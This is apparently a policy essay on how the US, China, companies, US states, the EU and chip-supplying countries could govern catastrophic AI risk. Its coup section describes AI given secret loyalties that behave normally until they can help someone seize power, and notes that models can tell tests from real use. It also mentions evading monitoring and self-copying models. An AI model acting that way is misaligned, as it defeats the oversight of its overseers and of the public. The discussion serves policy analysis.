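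### What do policymakers think of catastrophic risk?

Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams of the University of Warwick interviewed 16 people for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Some interviewees were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society. All of them worked on AI or biotechnology, though not always on catastrophes. The researchers started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others, then looked for patterns in the transcripts.

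The interviewees generally thought existing policies were inadequate and expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, when it would be too late. Several interviewees blamed governments' incentives. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not come, and states put their own citizens first in a crisis. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task.

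They were more hopeful about what individuals could do. One described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to relevant ethics research, although the member neither understood the subject nor cared about it. They disagreed about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One said such talk scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped to be able to use the original phrase with a four-star general within three to five years without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". Many saw the best prospects outside government, for example in professional standards and in rewarding scientists for work on safety.

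The study's sixteen participants partly recruited one another, so they can't represent policymakers in general, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim that they do. The bodies Nathan and Hyams list don't include the White House or the Chinese government, so the study is more informative about Congress than about the other two institutions. Its most useful idea is the distinction between risks that governments neglect almost by accident, because nobody has the time or the job of dealing with them, and risks that persist because powerful states or companies gain from the present situation. The 2022 Act addressed the first kind of risk. The end of New START is an example of the second, since all three leaders know about nuclear war and still disagree over who should give up weapons.

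### How far does state power carry over to AI?

| Risk | Who holds the dangerous technology | What the two governments can do directly | What they can't easily reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Nine governments | Cut, store or decline to use their own weapons | Other governments' arsenals |
| Engineered pandemic | Universities, state institutes and companies | Stop grants, license laboratories | Privately funded American work, secret or foreign laboratories |
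| Frontier AI | Mostly private companies | Restrict chips, access and purchases; in China, also block public release | Training and internal use, copies of open-weight models |

A US president can lower nuclear risk by changing orders to his own forces, but to lower AI risk he must first find out what a company is doing and then persuade or compel it to change course. Grants also give governments much less influence over AI than over biology, because the leading AI developers get money from investors and customers, while a university virologist may have to stop work if NIH funding ends. China's party-state has more ways to pressure a company than the US government does, but it also depends on private developers for its strongest models.

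Nuclear weapons also need material whose quantity outsiders can estimate. China has about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough for perhaps 1,000 warheads, so Kristensen and colleagues conclude that a much larger arsenal would require new production. Counting a country's AI chips similarly helps estimate how many large models it can train. The comparison fails once a model is trained, because its developer can easily copy the weights, while every warhead needs its own plutonium or uranium.

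Governments' existing powers are most useful against AI risks when an AI system can do harm only through something they already regulate. Someone who gets advice from an open-weight model on building a virus still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would help stop that person whichever model gave the advice, and Congress could require it without settling any argument about AI. There is no equivalent checkpoint for loss of control of an AI system, and the first warning might appear inside a company's own computers, which American officials have no general right to inspect.

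## Could these governments cause the catastrophe themselves?

A government strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project could also start one, use AI to fight a war, or use it to escape the limits on its own power. Critics of the American and Chinese governments worry about a state-led race to build the strongest AI, faster escalation in war, a small group seizing power, and political control over which models companies may release. The evidence is strongest for control of releases, because officials have already exercised it, and weakest for a seizure of power, which would require AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale.

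### Would a national AI project cut corners?

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment the highest priority rating in the system that puts defence orders ahead of others. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Congress does not appear to have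 set up such a programme.

Nationalisation would go further, because the state would own or run the developers. Barnett and Scher oppose any national project whose purpose is to win a race. They expect its managers to rush, leaving little time to notice a model behaving dangerously. China would probably see the project as a weapons programme, and might speed up its own work or threaten sabotage. Even if advanced AI turns out to be technically easy to make safe, a hurried project could still fail to do so. If everything worked, a few officials would hold a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world.

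Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could create the race that its supporters fear. They doubt that either country would soon start a war to stop the other's project, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This disbelief also makes leaders likely to underestimate the danger of losing control. No country has run a national project of this kind, so both papers rely on reasoning and comparisons with earlier arms races.

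States have a mixed record of running dangerous programmes safely. In 1979 a secret Soviet biological weapons plant leaked anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat for years. But the US Navy has operated nuclear reactors on ships since the 1950s without a known meltdown, under a central office with strict safety rules. The commission's proposal looks closer to the unsafe programmes, because it made speed the goal and neither of the two actions it listed for Congress concerned safety.

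Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the best case for a single project, though it ends up leaning against one. It points out that a single project would have no Western competitor to beat, would have fewer systems to protect from thieves, and could use the government's best security. If the project pooled the West's computing power, it might gain a longer lead over China and could use some of that lead to pause. Barnett and Scher also accept that Washington could halt one project more easily than several.

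But China might respond by centralising its own research and trying harder to steal the model weights. The US government might also find it politically difficult to pause a project it had justified as a way to beat China. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, having fewer teams can reduce the danger, while greater enmity increases it. Nationalisation could both reduce the number of teams and increase enmity. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively judges that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in one place.

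A government can also acquire a stake in AI without taking over a company. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through share purchases, government contracts, export controls and security vetoes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. A government that owned shares would lose money whenever it blocked a profitable release, so it might regulate less strictly. Kalash suggests putting any shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights.

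Calls for a full takeover come from people with very different aims. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he did not think this very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would be nationalised if they both destroyed office jobs and refused to work with the military. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Neither Karp in his warning nor Ackerman in his article explains how a government would run the laboratories more safely.

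### Could military AI speed up a war?

If one army uses AI to find targets in seconds, its opponent has to react just as fast. Officers on both sides then have less time to check what the software recommends. A wrong identification or a hacked sensor could lead to a strike before either government has called the other.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could make a crisis worse. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missile silos in satellite images, so both sides might expect to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its command systems. Some analysts also fear that AI will be able to find the submarines and mobile missiles a country needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, but a government that feared losing its missiles might still fire them early.

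The Pentagon is preparing to give AI a larger role in targeting. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg journalists saw the text, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that the speed of future wars might require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but contains none. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

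The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a person as "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can otherwise attack without approval. The April doctrine describes in-the-loop control as current practice and forecasts a move to something like on-the-loop control. In a fast battle, someone watching hundreds of drones may have no realistic chance to stop a mistake.

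Existing US policy requires reviews of autonomous weapons before the armed forces use them (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, "The Pentagon sees a wider role for AI"). In June, Trump ordered an update to the policy by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The military is creating new units anyway. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and by December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

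Both governments make firmer promises about nuclear weapons:

| Government | Position on human control | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order | Defence policy law for fiscal year 2025 |
| Trump administration | A human stays in the loop "in all cases" when a president starts or ends nuclear use | May 2026 |
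| Xi, jointly with Biden | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 |
| Chinese government | People bear ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control | November 2025 |

The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November, which covers major military operations, also lacks them.

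The Arms Control Association also argues in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but far from enough. One reason is that leaders may know only what software has selected for them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. A person who sees only an AI system's conclusion has less reason to doubt it.

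A president with ten minutes to decide could easily assume that an alarm from a "99.9% accurate" warning system is almost certainly real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In a crisis, when the chance might be 1%, about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

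AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might avoid some human errors of emotion and judgement, and could help monitor arms control agreements. A second system using different sensors could have let Petrov check the warning. These benefits depend on using AI to test a warning rather than to act on it sooner, but the new American doctrine emphasises speed.

AI is not publicly known to have led two states into a wider war, but outsiders may not learn when it contributes to a mistake. In 2026, a strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation but, Futurism reported, refused to say whether AI had helped select the school as a target.

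### Could a small group use AI to take over a state?

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and 190 legislators got in and voted within hours to lift martial law. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection.

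"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help that person take power. A few people could also keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack their opponents or design weapons. The head of an AI company could attempt some of this, but a head of state already has legal authority over an army.

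A US president trying to seize power could start with two lawful steps: giving AI agents the work of departing officials, and putting autonomous weapons under a short chain of command. The president could then give an illegal order when fewer people were in a position to refuse it. In China, the army already answers to the Party, so the danger is that AI would let one leader rule without the rest of the Party, or let the Party rule without the public's cooperation.

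| Check on power | United States | China | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who refuse | Officers swear an oath to the Constitution | The army serves the Party, but some officers have refused orders | Machines carry out the order |
| Officials who delay or object | Career staff, state and local governments | Local officials and rivals within the Party | AI agents do their work |
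| Courts | Can rule against a president | Work under the Party's leadership | Fewer people have to choose whether to obey a ruling |
| Legislature | Controls money and can remove a president | Works under the Party's leadership | Forces already in service need fewer paid staff |
| Elections | Competitive, and run by the states | No competitive national elections | Surveillance and manipulation of opponents |

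American checks are much stronger, but several depend on people obeying a judge or legislator. A court has no army, so a president who could act without human staff might ignore its rulings. The US also has the most capable AI, so this problem could arise there first.

China has fewer formal barriers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks it unlikely that anyone could now dissuade Xi from actions that risked a catastrophic war. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, so it may underestimate resistance inside the Party. Refusal can still have some effect. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the leadership had to rely on other commanders. Xi has repeatedly purged his officers, and if he distrusts his generals, he has a strong reason to rely on machines instead.

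The evidence so far concerns early steps. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which a would-be dictator would want. Trump's ban on unapproved changes to military AI makes it harder for the head of a company to insert a secret loyalty through an update, but it also removes an outside check on the government's misuse of the system.

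The best reply is that armies and ministries can't yet run without people. Drones and data centres need mechanics, guards and electricity, and large organisations usually adopt technology slowly. Opponents would also have AI if several companies sold it. Forethought also argues that competing developers have the skill and motive to expose a rival's misconduct. A leader who gives an army to AI also runs the risk that someone else, or nobody, controls it.

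These obstacles make a sudden takeover by AI unlikely in the near future, but they weaken as governments automate more work. A gradual takeover would also be hard to reverse, because the people most able to resist would have lost the jobs that gave them that power. The greatest concern for existential risk is that a takeover could be permanent, since past dictatorships have often ended when soldiers or officials changed sides, and AI systems might never do so.

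### Who controls the power to block a model?

Officials who can delay a new model can also demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. The company loses money every day it waits, so it may agree quietly instead of suing. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how officials might first require safeguards against cyberattacks, then ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel, who works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses China as a warning because its registration of AI services became a way to control what chatbots say about politics.

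Trump has used government purchasing to influence the opinions that AI models express. In his July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, he told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and "ideologically neutral", and singled out diversity programmes as a source of bias. A developer that refused could lose its government customers. The government has not publicly made approval of a release depend on a model's opinions. If it did, a developer that refused would lose all its customers for that model.

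There is better evidence that officials punished a critic. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It is less clear whether the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline had a similar motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called that order arbitrary and noted that the earlier feud made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attack on a disliked company. Allies of the administration denied any connection to the feud. The similar request to OpenAI two weeks later makes a purely personal motive less likely.

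Well-connected people can also influence the rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his White House post on AI in March 2026. He reportedly still persuaded Trump in May to delay the order on voluntary testing, then dropped his opposition when officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The article also reports that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions, and that the administration had cut the staff of the federal cybersecurity agency by a third. An agency with few experts is easier for a company or the White House to mislead.

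Even so, many of these critics want the government to be able to stop a release. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society has to bear. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, with developers sharing new models a few weeks early. That would work with a cooperative company, but if a developer ignored a serious warning, the testers could not stop the release. The risk of abuse is a good reason to limit the power to block a model, but if no one had that power, the least careful developer would decide how much danger everyone faced.

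### Limits on the government's own use of AI

Published criteria would be the easiest limit to introduce. Officials could keep the details of a cyberattack test secret and still announce which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long the review may last and what result would block a release. Companies and journalists could then see whether officials treated two similar models differently. A president could publish such criteria by order, but only a statute could prevent a successor from withdrawing them.

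A court could check whether officials had followed the criteria. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposed bill differ on whether a judge should act before or after a model goes offline. An order could combine speed with outside review by taking effect at once but expiring within days unless a judge extended it. Without access to classified evidence and independent technical advice, judges would probably accept whatever officials told them.

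Dividing authority makes it harder for one person to abuse the system. The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent body to test advanced models and possibly license them. That body could assess the danger while a separate official decided whether to block the release. The body would have little independence if the president could fire its leaders at will. Forethought suggests that if the government ever ran a single national AI project, it should let several companies adapt and sell the project's models, and limit the project's right to lobby or invest in the media. It warns that a powerful project could later abandon these rules, because they would depend on policy rather than competition.

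Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several developers and that no single person control a large autonomous force. Governments could also require AI systems in public service to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and this requirement would preserve something like that safeguard after machines take over their work. But commanders will worry that a system might refuse a lawful order during a battle. A practical compromise would be to require approval from people in separate chains of command whenever a system would use force inside the country.

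Secret loyalties are harder to detect. Testing the finished model is not enough, because some frontier models can distinguish tests from real use. Inspectors would also need to examine the training data and the records of who changed the model. Developers would need security that prevented anyone, including their own executives, from altering the model alone. For military AI, government approval of changes would be a better safeguard if it came from two offices that did not answer to the same official.

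In China, no independent court or legislature could enforce such limits against the Party's leaders. The leaders might still accept audits for secret loyalties, since a hidden instruction in the army's AI could help a rival remove them. Such audits would protect them from a coup but do little to stop them from using AI to make their own rule permanent.

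## Do companies, US states or other countries matter more?

The US and Chinese governments may be overrated, because neither builds the leading AI models. Companies decide when to train and release a model, and they employ most of the people who understand it. US states have passed the only American safety laws written for frontier developers. The European Union can fine those developers, and nobody could make the chips they need without factories and machines from Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. The experts surveyed in 2022 named Meta about as often as the three governments.

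### What companies decide alone

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, although no law required a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*). In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this as a "real competitive cost". Two months later, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next large model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from building new capabilities to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

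US officials are not publicly known to have controlled any model that early in its development. Even the June export order came after release. A few executives therefore currently have more say than the president at the stage that matters most for loss of control.

Companies' knowledge has limits, though, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed. Outsiders also have little way to check a company's claims about its own restraint. A post on techtrenches.dev notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run or will see when it starts. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The post argues that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The best evidence for this voluntary pause is therefore a document that the government requires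 to be accurate.

### Could companies keep a common limit?

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They present these limits as a way to keep people in charge while companies go on building smarter AI. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its developers' values, might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

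They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to the word or word fragment that comes next, its loss on that item is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure on 22 November. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to stop at a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

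On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought a limit based on loss alone had serious drawbacks. The first is that loss covers only pre-training. Developers then improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative") gives the figures he used for OpenAI's older models:

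| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change its training to make the number worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"). Kaplan's last objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

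Kaplan works for a competitor, but the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 support him. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those measures are harder to game than a single loss figure, but someone has to run the tests and inspect the company.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also give governments no specific role. Each company would have the same reasons to cheat as a government in a race. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them did would be about 73% for the three leading developers and 53% for six companies.

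Competition law is another obstacle, because American companies that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law even if they mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would endanger public safety. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as something laboratories could adopt individually, which would probably carry less legal risk than a contract among them but would also make the plan easier to abandon.

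Companies outside the agreement could also continue developing more capable models. If the American companies stopped at a common limit, Chinese developers might reach it in just over six months, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of how far they trail, and some of them would publish their models' weights.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which calls on developers to monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to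 Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord does not cap how capable the models may become.

Several of the executives have said that companies need outside help. In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and supported an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a few hours before OpenAI published its November proposal. They include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14 days, with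 an exception for safety work, and it decides which work counts as safety.

A company can therefore make its own models safer, or delay them, without the US government's permission, but it probably can't hold its rivals to the same standard for long. A shared limit might last a few months while three companies lead and all of them are worried. To keep it for longer, they would need a government to inspect them and penalise cheating, or at least to tell them that the agreement is legal.

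### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compare the three:

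| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audits from January 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
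| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's audit requirement is the strictest of these duties. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience.

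OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five state senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Developers won't usually build a separate model for Illinois, so the state's rules influence what they do everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard.

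That standard mostly requires disclosure. None of the three laws gives state officials a general power to approve a model or stop a training run. A $3 million fine is also tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 27,000 times as much, when it listed its shares in November. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may matter more to these companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard to game. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy for its real decisions.

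The compute threshold leaves another gap. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less. The three laws would not treat these models as frontier models, however capable they were. As of October, Chinese models had also stayed below the threshold.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump tried to block state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over these laws. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states or conflicts with existing federal rules. It also uses federal broadband money to pressure states. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026.

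An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Its argument about interstate commerce looks hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states. There is also no federal law on frontier safety for the state laws to conflict with.

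The order has not stopped states from legislating. New York revised the RAISE Act in spring 2026, and Illinois enacted its law in July. That month Latham & Watkins advised developers to prepare for all three laws and mentioned no federal suit against any of them. No court appears to have blocked any of the laws since. The order may still deter states that can't easily afford a long lawsuit or the loss of broadband grants.

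Congress is the greater threat to these laws because a single statute could override them, though it has refused to pass one so far. All three states have also prepared for a federal standard by letting developers follow federal rules instead, if the state accepts those rules as substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include audits at least as strict as its own. States can act alone while Congress hasn't legislated, and Congress could use their laws as a model. But states can't regulate chip exports or negotiate with Beijing, and their officials lack the classified knowledge needed for the best tests of AI weapons risks.

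### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, specifically covers loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

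The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, or 100 times the highest penalty in Illinois. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The lower threshold would probably also cover the largest Chinese models. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk.

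On paper, this gives the EU more power over a finished model than any American state has. But a developer can avoid the rules by staying out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld some models from European users because of regulatory uncertainty there. Leaving would be much more expensive for a company that earns much of its income from European businesses, so the threat of withdrawal may apply mostly to free or experimental models.

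The US government can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European businesses and governments depend on American models and chips, and the Commission would have to weigh that dependence before banning a leading product. It can probably enforce testing and reporting requirements on its own. Keeping a major American model off the European market for months would be much harder if the White House objected, and no European order could stop the developer from using the model in the United States.

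### Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan

A country that makes essential chip equipment can, in theory, slow everyone down. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its extreme ultraviolet machines, and it has never let one go to China. Japanese companies dominate several other parts of the supply chain, including the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits on silicon. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, whose government licenses exports of strategic goods and in 2025 added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers.

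If the Dutch government stopped all exports of these machines, developers could still use the chips they have, and TSMC could keep making more with the machines already in its factories. The main effect would come over several years, as those machines wore out and TSMC couldn't add new ones. This would be too slow to stop a dangerous training run, but it could limit how much compute the world had in the 2030s.

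The three governments have rarely used this power against Washington's wishes. The Netherlands blocked the sales to China after pressure from the first Trump administration, and the Dutch and Japanese governments both tightened their controls in 2023 after talks with the Biden administration. ASML's machines also contain American technology, including a light source made in San Diego, which gives Washington a legal claim to control where they are sent. Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence against China.

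Beijing can apply pressure too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. These countries can strengthen or weaken a policy that Washington or Beijing wants, but any one of them would probably be unable to enforce a worldwide limit on AI that both opposed.

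### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have mostly made declarations. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call therefore lacks both governments with direct authority over the leading developers and one of the three leading companies.

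Even without a treaty, the shared warnings could be useful if an American company's AI agents broke into computers in France. The signatories would first have to settle the same practical questions that Washington and Beijing face with their incident channel.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly can recommend such a framework but can't force a state to accept it. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them, and the Trump administration has rejected central international control of AI. Smaller countries can still agree on definitions and reporting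 forms that the two powers might adopt later, but they can't inspect data centres in the United States or China without permission.

### Models nobody can recall

All these institutions, including the three governments, have less control over open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. A court can order websites to remove them, and the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from Europe, but a user in Illinois or Italy who already has a copy can still run it on rented chips.

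A developer and the government of the country where it works decide whether to release a model. For the leading open-weight models that country is China, so the Chinese government's decision on export licences matters more than any Californian or EU law. The US president is no more able to recall Kimi K3 than a European commissioner is.

Many more governments can protect their own people against misuse, and they don't need permission from Washington or Beijing to screen DNA orders, repair hospital software or prosecute criminals. These measures offer much less protection against a model that acts on its own and can copy itself to computers in countries that have taken no precautions.
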